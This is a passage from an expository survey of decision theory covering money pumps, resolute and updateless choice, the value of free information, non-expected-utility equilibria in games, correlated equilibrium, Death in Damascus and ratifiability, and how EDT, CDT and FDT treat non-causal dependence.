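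She reasons backwards from the last step. With the utilities and risk function from the Allais table, the exchange is worth about 1.16 to her, compared with 1 for keeping the million, so she knows she would accept it. Refusing to pay therefore gives her gamble 1B, which is worth 0.9841. If an extra dollar is never worth more to her than the one before, $990,000 is worth at least 0.99. So she pays the trader $10,000, even though she would have kept the whole million by refusing both offers, whichever ticket he drew.

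Other people with Allais's preferences might keep the million at the last step, so this pump would fail against them. The trader can then use a second version, where the agent starts with the risky investment on tickets 1–11 and nothing on the rest. If one of tickets 1–11 is drawn, he offers to exchange the investment for a certain million. She would accept, which would turn 2B into 2A. Because she prefers 2B, she will pay something at the start to prevent the exchange.

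The investor pays because she thinks ahead. If she never did, she would refuse to pay $10,000 for nothing, and then accept the exchange if the trader offered it. The trader would get no fee, but she would end up with a gamble she would have paid to avoid.

Gustafsson criticises the preferences that put the agent in this position, but he does not claim that paying is a mistake, given how she will choose later. To conclude from the payment that these preferences are irrational, he needs two controversial assumptions. The first, which he calls decision-tree separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. It plays the same role as Hammond's consistency premise. The second is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation. A critic may doubt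 this, since a preference might serve someone well throughout her life and cost her money only if she met an unusually well-informed trader.

### Keeping to the plan

An agent can defeat the trader by being resolute, a policy McClennen defends. She decides at the start to refuse both offers. When the trader draws ticket 7, she follows her plan and turns down the exchange, though she would accept it if no offer or plan had come before. She keeps her million and pays nothing. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes Hammond's claim that the structure of a decision tree "must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. The resolute investor satisfies that requirement here, since she ends up with the certain million in both the early tree and the late one, but she gives up consistency.

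Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and argues that none of them answers the money-pump argument. Four of them could help the investor:

- She could act against her preference. Gustafsson objects that her preferences already include everything she cares about, so she would be turning down what she wants more, all things considered. At the start, the plan was better than ending up with gamble 1B. Once the trader has drawn ticket 7, the alternative is the exchange, which she likes better than the plan.
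- She could change her preference when she adopts the plan. But if she has to do that to avoid paying, her original preference still looks irrational. In Gustafsson's phrase, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments."
- She could make herself unable to accept the exchange. This is a further option that the original tree did not include, and if binding herself is expensive enough, she will pay the trader instead.
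- She could care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that the bare fact of having made a plan gives her no reason to follow it, and that opportunities she has already lost are sunk costs.

When he objects to acting against preference and to valuing plans, he assumes that only what lies ahead can give the investor a reason. A resolute chooser denies that assumption. The investor may say that she wanted a guarantee of a million on every ticket and that turning down the exchange on ticket 7 is her part in providing it, and no fact about her remaining options refutes this.

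But her view has a problem even if she is right about that. Suppose a second investor, with the same money and the same attitude to risk, first hears about the exchange after the trader has drawn ticket 7. This investor has no plan to follow, so she should accept. The two investors face the same options with the same probabilities and care about the same things, yet one should accept and the other should refuse. Resolution also protects people only from offers they have foreseen, because nobody can keep to a plan that does not cover the case.

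Consistency over time therefore leads to expected utility only if each later choice has to be judged on its own. Someone who maximises expected utility can easily accept that condition. She values gamble 1B at 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × (10/11 × 1.4) = 1.03, so raising the value of the branch with tickets 1–11 also raises the value of the whole gamble. The best plan she can make in advance consists of the choices that will look best when she makes them. The investor who uses REU has no such guarantee, because the weight she gives to a result depends on the other results in the gamble.

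### When free information helps

The person thinking of living on a boat might get a free report from a surveyor before deciding. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931.

Without a report, moving onto the boat has an expected utility of 110, and staying at home has a utility of 100. Suppose the surveyor is equally reliable about sound and rotten boats, and so is equally likely to give either report.

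| Surveyor's reliability | Best choice after "sound" | Best choice after "rotten" | Expected utility before the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | go (119) | go (101) | 110 |
| 80% | go (164) | stay (100) | 132 |
| 100% | go (200) | stay (100) | 150 |

The least reliable surveyor is no use to her, because she would go whatever he reported. The others help because she can change her mind after bad news. In general, if the possible reports are E₁, …, Eₙ, the value of choosing after the report is:

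P(E₁)·(best expected utility given E₁) + … + P(Eₙ)·(best expected utility given Eₙ)

Choosing after seeing a report has at least as much expected utility as choosing now. Whatever the report, the agent could still take the option that is best now, and that option's expected utility, averaged over the possible reports, equals its expected utility now. Picking the best option after each report does at least as well.

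The proof depends on four assumptions besides the maximisation of expected utility:

- The report is one of a fixed list of answers, exactly one of which is true.
- The agent will update by conditioning on the answer, and she knows that she will.
- Looking costs nothing, and has no bearing on the states that determine her payoffs.
- All her original options remain open, and she may choose differently after different answers.

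Each of these can fail. Skyrms asks whether what an agent learns is always a proposition to which she had already given a probability. Someone who fears misreading a medical test may have a good reason not to take it. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". On their view, looking is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

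Giving up independence can make free information harmful even when the other assumptions hold. Suppose someone who uses REU must choose between the Allais gambles 1A and 1B. Knowing nothing about the ticket, she chooses 1A, which is worth 1. A friend then offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether the ticket is one of 1–11. If it isn't, both gambles pay a million. If it is, she will choose 1B. Hearing the answer therefore amounts to choosing 1B from the start, which is worth only 0.9841, so she refuses to listen. Wakker (1988) showed that violating independence can always lead to such a refusal if the agent's preferences are otherwise complete, transitive and suitably continuous, and she chooses afresh after learning the answer.

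A resolute agent does not have this problem. She can plan to choose 1A whatever her friend tells her, so an offer of information only adds to the plans available to her. But she must commit herself to ignoring the answer, even if she will want to act on it.

Whether an agent has reason to avoid information also depends on the supposition rule. Schwarz describes a Newcomb problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before she chooses, and the predictor has taken into account how she will respond to this offer. If she follows EDT and looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, as she would if they were transparent. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, she therefore expects about $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed. An agent who follows CDT would take both boxes whether or not she looked, so she has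 no reason to avoid looking.

This case arguably breaks Good's assumption that looking has no bearing on the states, since for EDT the decision to look is evidence that the box is empty. If so, whether the assumption holds depends on the supposition rule. Nielsen (2024) made this dependence precise for agents who maximise expected utility, varying both how they suppose an act and how they learn. Under his assumptions, free information is always worth having if and only if they learn by conditioning and suppose an act by imaging. Imaging, a form of CDT, moves the probability of each world to the most similar world in which they perform the act.

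Causal theorists still have to be careful about what counts as free information. In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist has put $1 in one of two boxes, and the agent can expect to get it if she chooses unaided. Someone then hands her a note that she thinks has a 90 per cent chance of naming the right box. If she reads it she will follow it, and her expected payoff will fall to $0.90, because the note is a less reliable guide to the money than her unaided choice. According to Schwarz, an agent who follows CDT should leave the note unread.

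### Policies in a world with predictors

For someone who maximises expected utility, deciding afresh at each point usually gives the same result as following the best plan. The exception is when what happens on one branch of a decision tree depends on what she would do on another. A predictor can create this dependence, but Hammond's trees exclude it because they fix the probabilities at each chance point regardless of what the agent would do later.

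Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a case of this kind. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert, and dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she will pay. Once she is in the city, paying costs her $1,000 and brings her nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend that she refuse. The driver will probably foresee this and leave her in the desert.

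Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure, since the agent sees $1 million that is there only because the predictor forecast that she would leave the $1,000.

Counterfactual mugging is harder to accept. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her Z dollars, but only if she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the $100.

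In each case the recommendation depends on whether the agent evaluates a policy from the start or an act given what she has seen. In the table, utilities equal dollars and Z is $10,000. "Pay" in the second row means leaving the $1,000 in its box.

| | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing | Paying now | Refusing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
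| Transparent boxes, both full | $990,010 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | $4,950 | $0 | −$100 | $0 |

For example, a hitchhiker with the policy of paying has a 99 per cent chance of rescue, which costs her $1,000, and a 1 per cent chance of death. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, the expected value of her policy is 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.

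An updateless agent chooses using the first two columns, which give the value of each policy before she has observed anything. Her acts can still depend on what she sees, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. But when she compares policies, she also counts the branches that her observations have ruled out. That is why the updateless theories in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* recommend leaving the $1,000 even when both boxes are full.

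An updateless agent, unlike a resolute one, does not need to have made a plan. A resolute hitchhiker who sincerely resolves in the desert to pay will pay in the city. But if the predictor in the counterfactual mugging turns up unannounced after tossing the coin, a resolute agent has made no resolution and may refuse to pay. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that would have been best before the toss.

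Whether she should pay also depends on her scoring rule. The policy of paying gives her an even chance of losing $100 or gaining a prize of Z, so its expected value is 0.5 × Z − $50, which is positive when Z exceeds $100. Someone who uses REU with r(p) = p² values the policy at −$100 + 0.25 × (Z + $100), so she pays only if the prize is more than $300. An updateless agent who follows maximin refuses to pay however large the prize is, because she considers only the possible loss.

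### Should anyone pay after the coin has landed?

Updateless agents do well on average. Out of 1,000 people who would pay the mugger, about 500 lose $100 and 500 win $10,000, while people who would refuse get nothing. Followers of CDT would sign a binding contract to pay if they knew about the game before the predictor examined them, and a hitchhiker in the desert would do the same. It seems odd that a rational person should need a contract to make her follow the policy she can already see is best. An updateless agent gets the benefit of such contracts without having to foresee each situation or find someone to enforce the agreement.

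Causal theorists reply that signing, like taking the pill before Newcomb's problem, makes the predictor more likely to award the prize, whereas paying after tails without a contract causes only the loss of $100. The 500 people who saw tails and paid are all worse off than those who saw tails and refused. As in Newcomb's problem, each side can point to a comparison of winnings that favours it.

Paying the driver is easier to defend than paying the mugger, because a hitchhiker who pays was probably rescued because the driver foresaw that she would. Someone who pays the mugger gets nothing, and the prize that might have justified the policy was available only in a case that she knows did not occur. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice applies with more force here, since she may never have made a plan to pay. If her reasons can come only from what can still happen, she has no reason to pay.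 A defender of updateless choice has to hold that a policy's merits are a reason to follow it even on a branch where following it brings only a loss.

The theory also has to specify the earlier standpoint from which the agent chooses her policy. Suppose that before meeting anyone, she thought she was equally likely to meet the mugger or a second stranger, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the mugger. From that standpoint, paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 and refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, so she should refuse the mugger, even after she meets him and learns that the second stranger does not exist. If she instead chooses from a standpoint where she knows which stranger she has met but not how the coin landed, she should pay. Both standpoints precede the toss, so telling her to choose a policy in advance does not determine which one to use.

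## Expected utility in game theory

An agent can treat a predictor as part of the world because the predictor follows a fixed rule. In a game, the other players are also making choices, and each may be trying to work out what she will do. A game specifies the players, the strategies they can use, and what each player gets from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy does better against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

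Von Neumann and Morgenstern presented their theory of utility in a book about games, and most later game theory assumes that players maximise expected utility. Some of that work does not depend on the assumption.

### Equilibria without expected utility

A pure strategy is a definite action, such as defecting. Joint defection is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma because, when the other player defects, each player prefers the payoff of 1 from defecting to the 0 from cooperating. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so joint defection would still be an equilibrium if they were 500, 3, 2 and −40 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

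Attitudes to risk don't affect pure equilibria either, since a player who takes the others' actions as given is comparing certain outcomes. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, point this out for people who follow cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people actually evaluate gambles. Such people may give too much weight to small probabilities, but they have the same pure equilibria as everyone else. A player needs probabilities once they are unsure what the others will do.

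A population can also settle into an equilibrium although none of its members maximises anything. John Nash suggested this reading in his 1950 thesis, where he imagined many people playing a game repeatedly and gradually learning which strategies pay. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* explains the standard model, replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less. Suppose that animals meet in pairs to contest food. Two hawks fight and get −1 each, two doves share and get 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and leaves it with 0. If a fraction h of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are:

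- Hawk: h × (−1) + (1 − h) × 2 = 2 − 3h
- Dove: h × 0 + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h

Hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when they are common, so the population moves towards half of each. Hawks and doves do equally well at that frequency, as in a Nash equilibrium. Each type's average payoff is calculated like an expected utility, but the weights are the frequencies of actual encounters, and the animals need no beliefs or preferences about lotteries.

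Evolution does not always lead to a Nash equilibrium. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types, and each type outcompetes one of the others and loses to the third, so their proportions keep cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors. A population can also leave a Nash equilibrium if a rare newcomer does as well as the majority type against the majority, and better than the majority type against other newcomers.

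### Mixed strategies and zero-sum games

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In the game below, two players each show heads or tails. The table gives the amount player 2 then pays player 1.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | $3 | $0 |
| Player 1 shows tails | $0 | $1 |

In matching pennies, player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Whatever pair of actions they choose, one of them would rather have done something else. Nash proved that every finite game still has an equilibrium if players maximise expected utility and can use mixed strategies, which give each action a probability.

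Let utility equal dollars, and suppose that player 2 shows heads with probability y. Heads is then worth 3y to player 1, and tails is worth 1 − y. These are equal when y is 1/4. By the same reasoning, player 2 is indifferent when player 1 shows heads with probability 1/4. If both use this mixture, neither can gain by changing it, and player 1 wins 75 cents on average.

The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. In such games, maximising expected utility against the other player's equilibrium strategy fits with a much more cautious rule, which is to choose the strategy whose expected payoff is highest in the worst case. The argument is short:

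1. In equilibrium, player 2 is keeping player 1's winnings as low as he can, given her strategy. Her strategy therefore guarantees her an average of at least 75 cents, whatever he does.
2. Player 1 is winning as much as she can, given his strategy. So nothing she could do would win her more than 75 cents against it.
3. No strategy of hers can therefore guarantee more than 75 cents, and the one she is using is the best in the worst case.

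Player 1 plans for the worst that player 2 could do, but she still averages over the results of her own randomising. This makes her less cautious than the sailor who looked only at the worst outcome. That sailor's rule would not help to choose a strategy in this game, because every strategy might win nothing.

The two ways of choosing give different answers when player 2 plays badly. If player 1 thinks he will show heads half the time, showing heads has an expected value of $1.50 and she should do it. Her cautious mixture would still win only 75 cents on average.

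Expected utility has another role in Bayesian games, where players have private information. Suppose that a painting is worth $100 to a bidder in a sealed auction. Her only rival is equally likely to bid $40 or $70, depending on how much he wants it. If she bids $41, she has an even chance of gaining $59, so her expected gain is $29.50. If she bids $71, she gains $29 for certain. She should bid $41 if she maximises expected utility, but $71 if she uses REU with r(p) = p², because the lower bid is then worth 0.25 × $59 = $14.75.

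A strategy in such a game specifies a bid for every value the painting might have to the bidder. John Harsanyi treated players as choosing these strategies before they learn their own values. Choosing in advance is harmless if they maximise expected utility, as it is for other plans. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, points out that players who violate the independence axiom will generally rank strategies differently before and after they learn their private information, like the investor with the stockbroker.

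### A game without a Nash equilibrium

Mixed equilibria depend heavily on the independence axiom. If player 1 maximises expected utility and finds heads and tails equally good, she finds every mixture of them equally good too, because its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs. So she is willing to show heads a quarter of the time, although she doesn't prefer this to any other mixture. The only purpose of randomising this way is to stop player 2 from exploiting her.

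Now suppose that she uses REU with r(p) = p², and that she shows heads with probability x. She wins $3 with probability xy and $1 with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The value of her strategy is:

REU = [xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)]² × 1 + (xy)² × 2

Heads is worth 3y² and tails is worth (1 − y)², so she is indifferent between them when y is about 0.366. A fair coin toss is worse than either:

| Player 1's strategy | Chance of $3 | Chance of $1 | REU |
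|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 36.6% | 0% | 0.402 |
| Tails | 0% | 63.4% | 0.402 |
| Toss a fair coin | 18.3% | 31.7% | 0.317 |

This holds in general because, for any value of y, the graph of REU against x curves upwards like a bowl, so its highest point is at one end. Player 1 will therefore never use a mixed strategy in equilibrium. But if she shows heads for certain, player 2 shows tails, and she would then rather show tails. If she shows tails for certain, he shows heads, and she would then rather show heads. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, even if player 2 maximises expected utility.

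Crawford used this game, with any two unequal prizes, to show that players who dislike randomising may have no Nash equilibrium. The prizes must be unequal because, if both were $1 and player 2 showed heads half the time, player 1 would have an even chance of winning whatever she did, and so no reason to avoid a mixture. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that zero-sum games have equilibria of this kind only if each payoff appears equally often in every row and every column, which is very rare.

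Some people who violate independence like randomising. The mother with one treat prefers a coin toss to either definite choice. Crawford cites an experiment in which Coombs and Huang asked people to rank two lotteries and a mixture of the two. Of the rankings, 45 per cent were inconsistent with expected utility, and of these, 59 per cent fitted a liking for mixtures and 41 per cent a dislike of them. Nash's theorem still holds if players like mixtures, but they may not want to stick to the outcome of a mixed strategy. Phade and Anantharam describe Alice, who prefers a 34 per cent chance of $20,000 to a 17 per cent chance of $30,000, but would most like a device that gives her the second gamble one time in 17 and the first otherwise. If the device selects the second gamble, she will want to switch, so she can use the mixed strategy only if something commits her to the result.

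### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford's solution for players who dislike randomising is to place the probabilities in the players' beliefs instead of their strategies. Player 2 can be unsure what player 1 will do even if she does not toss a coin. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player has a probability distribution over the other's actions, and gives positive probability only to strategies that are best responses to the other's beliefs. In the example, this happens when player 1 is 36.6 per cent confident that player 2 will show heads, and player 2, if he maximises expected utility, is 25 per cent confident that she will. Each then finds heads and tails equally good and picks one without randomising.

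Crawford proved that every finite game in which the players know each other's payoffs has an equilibrium in beliefs, provided that their preferences are continuous. If their preferences also satisfy the independence axiom, this equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium. So an equilibrium in beliefs does not require expected utility, but expected utility is needed to guarantee that players are willing to randomise in line with those beliefs.

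A sceptic may ask why player 2 should be exactly 25 per cent confident of heads when player 1 has no more reason to show heads than tails. Harsanyi gave an answer in 1973 for ordinary mixed strategies. If each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, in ways only that player knows, then player 1 usually has a small reason to prefer one side of the coin and acts on it without randomising. Her behaviour looks random to player 2 because he cannot see her reasons.

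Another way to save Nash equilibrium is to question how player 1 evaluated the coin toss. The REU calculation multiplied her probabilities by player 2's and treated the result as a single lottery. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, consider players who don't do this. If player 1 thinks of her own toss as coming first, she can work out that heads and tails are each worth 0.402, and conclude that a toss between them is also worth 0.402. Players who reason like this always have a Nash equilibrium. But if she thinks of player 2 as moving first, with her toss then settling the result, there may again be no equilibrium. It seems odd that the imagined order should matter when neither player can see what the other has done.

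### How common is the failure?

*When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers* (Fiat and Papadimitriou, 2010) shows that Crawford's example is typical. It calls a player's valuation of gambles concave if a mixture of two strategies is always worth at least the corresponding average of their values. A valuation is strictly convex if the mixture is always worth less than that average, unless the two strategies lead to the same distribution of payoffs. Nash's theorem still holds if all players have concave valuations. If they all have strictly convex valuations, almost no game has an equilibrium in which anyone randomises.

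"Almost no game" here means that the result covers every game in which two different actions by a player never produce the same distribution of payoffs, whatever the others do. A game meets this condition if each player's payoffs are all different, and a small random error in every payoff would be enough to make them different. Such games can still have pure equilibria. About 63 per cent of large games with randomly chosen payoffs have one, and the remaining 37 per cent or so have no equilibrium at all.

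Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that, for several valuations, deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium is NP-complete. No known method solves every large problem of this type in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Their main example of a valuation is the expected payoff minus its variance. It has little appeal as a standard of rationality, because someone who used it would refuse a free ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $100, which has an expectation of 10 and a variance of 900. But their theorem about mixed equilibria does not depend on this example, since REU with r(p) = p² is also strictly convex. A defender of REU therefore can't attribute the problem to an eccentric rule, though she can say that a theory of rational choice need not guarantee that a group of people will reach a Nash equilibrium.

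### Where the probabilities come from

Even for players who maximise expected utility, the instruction to maximise seldom settles what to do. Two drivers are heading towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives this game, known as chicken, the following payoffs:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
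|---|---|---|
| Driver swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver who thinks that the other will swerve with probability s gets an expected utility of 2 + 4s from swerving and 7s from going straight. She should go straight if s is more than 2/3. That advice is useless until she has a value for s, and the other driver's choice depends on what he thinks about her. (The maximin rule no longer agrees with equilibrium either. It tells both drivers to swerve, but then each would do better by going straight.)

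One approach assumes only that everyone maximises expected utility, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, where that belief gives positive probability only to actions they could justify in the same way. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, treat rationalizability as what common knowledge of rationality implies on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is rationalizable. In chicken, both actions are, so two rational drivers can crash. Each may go straight because she wrongly expects the other to swerve, and each can explain why the other would.

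A Nash equilibrium removes such mistakes by requiring each player to respond to what the others are actually doing. Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔. But Aumann asks why either player should assume that the other will play a particular equilibrium. Each has a reason to play their part only if they expect the other to do the same. They would have that reason if they knew each other's strategies, but that is a lot to assume.

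Aumann's alternative is correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both drivers swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second swerves. The mediator then privately tells each driver whether to swerve.

- A driver told to swerve thinks that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4, and going straight is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5.
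- A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve. Going straight is worth 7, and swerving is worth 6.

Both players therefore follow their instructions, and each has an expected payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. This is more than each expects from the mixed Nash equilibrium, and choosing at random among the Nash equilibria could not give both players 5.

Real drivers rarely have a mediator, but Aumann shows that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without one. He models their situation as a set of possible states of the world, each of which specifies what every player does and knows. If all players start with the same probabilities for these states, and each maximises expected utility given her own information in every state, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium can arise this way.

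The theorem explains the players' beliefs by assuming that they all started with the same probabilities, an assumption that Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls controversial. Aumann defends it on the ground that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He also shows that the theory makes weak predictions without it. In one of his zero-sum games, the reasonable result is that one player gains 1 and the other loses 1, but if their starting probabilities may differ, each can expect to gain 3. A critic can accept all this and still doubt that two strangers start with the same probabilities, because the need for stronger predictions is a poor reason to think that they do.

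Players who do not maximise expected utility still need to know a good deal about one another for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends earlier results about what players must know to many preferences that violate the independence axiom. Such players may also have no correlated equilibrium, since Fiat and Papadimitriou found that Crawford's game has none if both players value a gamble at the average of its best and worst possible payoffs.

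### Correlation and deviation

Players can expect other people's choices to go together without thinking that one causes another. Brandenburger and Dekel give an example with three players. The first chooses up or down and the second chooses left or right. The third bets on what they will do:

- Bet A pays 1 if the first player chooses up.
- Bet B pays 0.7 if the others choose up and left, or down and right.
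- Bet C pays 1 if the first player chooses down.

Suppose the third player thinks "up and left" and "down and right" are equally likely and rules out everything else. Bets A and C are then worth 0.5 each, and B is worth 0.7. If she had to treat the others' choices as independent, B could never be her best bet. Evidential and causal theorists can both let her choose B, because the correlation is between the other two players' choices and she is only betting on it.

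The usual definitions of equilibrium treat a player's choice as causal decision theory does, setting aside any correlation between her own choice and the other players' choices. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. In a correlated equilibrium, a player likewise conditions on the mediator's message but not on whether she obeys it. The driver who is told to swerve thinks the other driver has a 50 per cent chance of swerving, and she uses that probability to evaluate both swerving and going straight.

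Aumann acknowledges that this may look puzzling, because a player's information in his model includes her own choice. He replies that she is really conditioning on the information that led her to choose, which resembles the tickle defence. The reply is less convincing when something other than that information connects her choice with the other player's, such as the shared way of reasoning in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Joint cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium there, even if the twins are certain they will act alike, because the definition compares each twin's payoff from cooperating with what she would get by defecting while the other still cooperates.

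### Death in Damascus

A single person can face the same instability as the two players with their coins. Gibbard and Harper describe a man in Damascus who meets Death and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death will go to the city he wrote in his appointment book weeks ago, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man would be.

Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and suppose that the prediction is 99 per cent accurate whichever city the man chooses. The causal expected utility of each option depends on how likely he thinks he is to stay:

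| Probability that he will stay | Probability that the book says Damascus | Staying | Fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.2% | 10.8 | 89.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 10.8% | 89.2 | 10.8 |

CDT favours whichever city the man does not expect to choose. Once he decides to flee, he has reason to think that Death is waiting in Aleppo and that he should stay in Damascus. EDT gives both options a value of 1, since he will almost certainly die in either place. According to the reference page *Death in Damascus*, EDT recommends whichever city would make his last days more comfortable.

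Newcomb's problem does not have this instability, because CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent expects to do.

Jeffrey introduced a test that separates the two cases. An act is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent has decided to perform it. The test distinguishes deciding on an act from carrying it out. An agent who has decided to take one box thinks that the million is probably there, but sees that she would get $1,000 more by taking both. Only taking both boxes is therefore ratifiable. In Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for a single agent. The comparison with games is close because a ratifiable act is a best response to the prediction that the agent will perform it.

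Where no act passes the test, causal theorists such as Skyrms look for an equilibrium of deliberation. The man begins with some probability of staying. He calculates the causal expected utilities, becomes slightly more inclined towards the better option, revises his opinion about Death's book, and calculates again. If he adjusts gradually enough, he stops when he thinks he is equally likely to stay or flee, because the two options are then equally good. His final state is like Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs, in that he assigns equal probabilities to his two acts but need not toss a coin to choose between them.

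In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz uses this idea to answer an objection from Ahmed. Suppose the man can pay a small fee to let a coin decide where he goes, and Death can't predict the coin. Paying seems well worth it, since the coin gives him a 50 per cent chance of survival and his own choices give him about 1 per cent. But if he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, then by CDT staying in Damascus also gives him a 50 per cent chance, and he should save the fee. Schwarz replies that the man can't rationally resolve to stay, because leaning towards Damascus would make Aleppo look better. That is true, but it doesn't show that he should pay, because, as Schwarz says, the equilibrium appears to be the point where the man is exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin. People in his position who pay survive half the time, while those who don't pay nearly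 always die. A causal theorist has to reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the man shouldn't base his decision on these averages.

Yudkowsky raised a related objection in conversation with Joyce. Suppose the man can also buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he survives. At equilibrium he thinks he has an even chance of surviving, so the ticket seems worth $5.50 and he buys it. Yet he knows that Death finds nearly everyone, and on that basis the ticket is worth about 11 cents.

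Andy Egan's psychopath button raises a doubt about the equilibrium itself. Pressing the button kills all psychopaths. Someone values pressing it at 10 if he is not a psychopath and at −100 if he is, and not pressing at 0. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath, but thinks only a psychopath would be likely to press. If his probability of being a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses and 0 given that he doesn't, his deliberation stops when he thinks he is about 10 per cent likely to press. His probability of being a psychopath is then 1/11, and pressing is worth 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 100 = 0. The theory therefore treats pressing and not pressing as equally good, but many people think he plainly shouldn't press.

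Some theorists say that the equilibrium is a "mixed decision", which the agent can adopt instead of either act. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases the proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. He tentatively prefers Joyce's version of deliberation.

Schwarz himself has doubts about requiring agents to reach an equilibrium. He imagines that Death predicts the man's choice correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but that Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up undecided. The man would do better to commit firmly to one city, which gives him a 40 per cent chance of living, although neither choice is ratifiable. One could insist that anything he does is irrational. Schwarz would prefer a theory that still recommends something in such a case, but he isn't sure what.

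## Kinds of dependence without causation

Death's appointment book, the contents of the opaque box and a twin's choice are all correlated with what the agent does, although she causes none of them. Such correlations can arise in at least four ways, and decision theories disagree about which of them an agent should take into account.

| Source of the correlation | Example | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
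| Coincidence | A woman in Paris and a man in Tokyo, who have never heard of each other, ordered fish on the same five days | counts it only if she expects it to continue | ignores it | ignores it |
| Common cause | Two neighbours carry umbrellas on the same days because they hear the same weather forecast | counts it unless she knows the cause | ignores it | ignores it |
| Prediction | A baker who knows a customer's tastes sets aside a rye loaf before she has decided what to buy | counts it unless she knows what he went by | ignores it | counts it if he worked out how she would reason |
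| Same computation | Two copies of a chess program play the same move in the same position | counts it | ignores it | counts it |

EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, not past records. If the woman and the man have ordered the same meal five times by coincidence, she has no reason to expect a sixth match, so her order is no evidence about his. Similarly, someone who has heard the weather forecast can guess what her neighbour will carry without considering what she will carry herself. CDT ignores all four correlations because changing the agent's act would not change the other event.

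To a causal theorist, prediction is another case of common cause, since the customer's tastes explain both her purchase and the baker's guess. Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters how the predictor works. A good predictor models the agent's reasoning, so if that reasoning had reached a different conclusion, the forecast would have been different too. If the baker had only noticed that rye sells well on Fridays, his forecast would not depend on how this customer thinks about bread, and FDT would treat it like the neighbour's umbrella.

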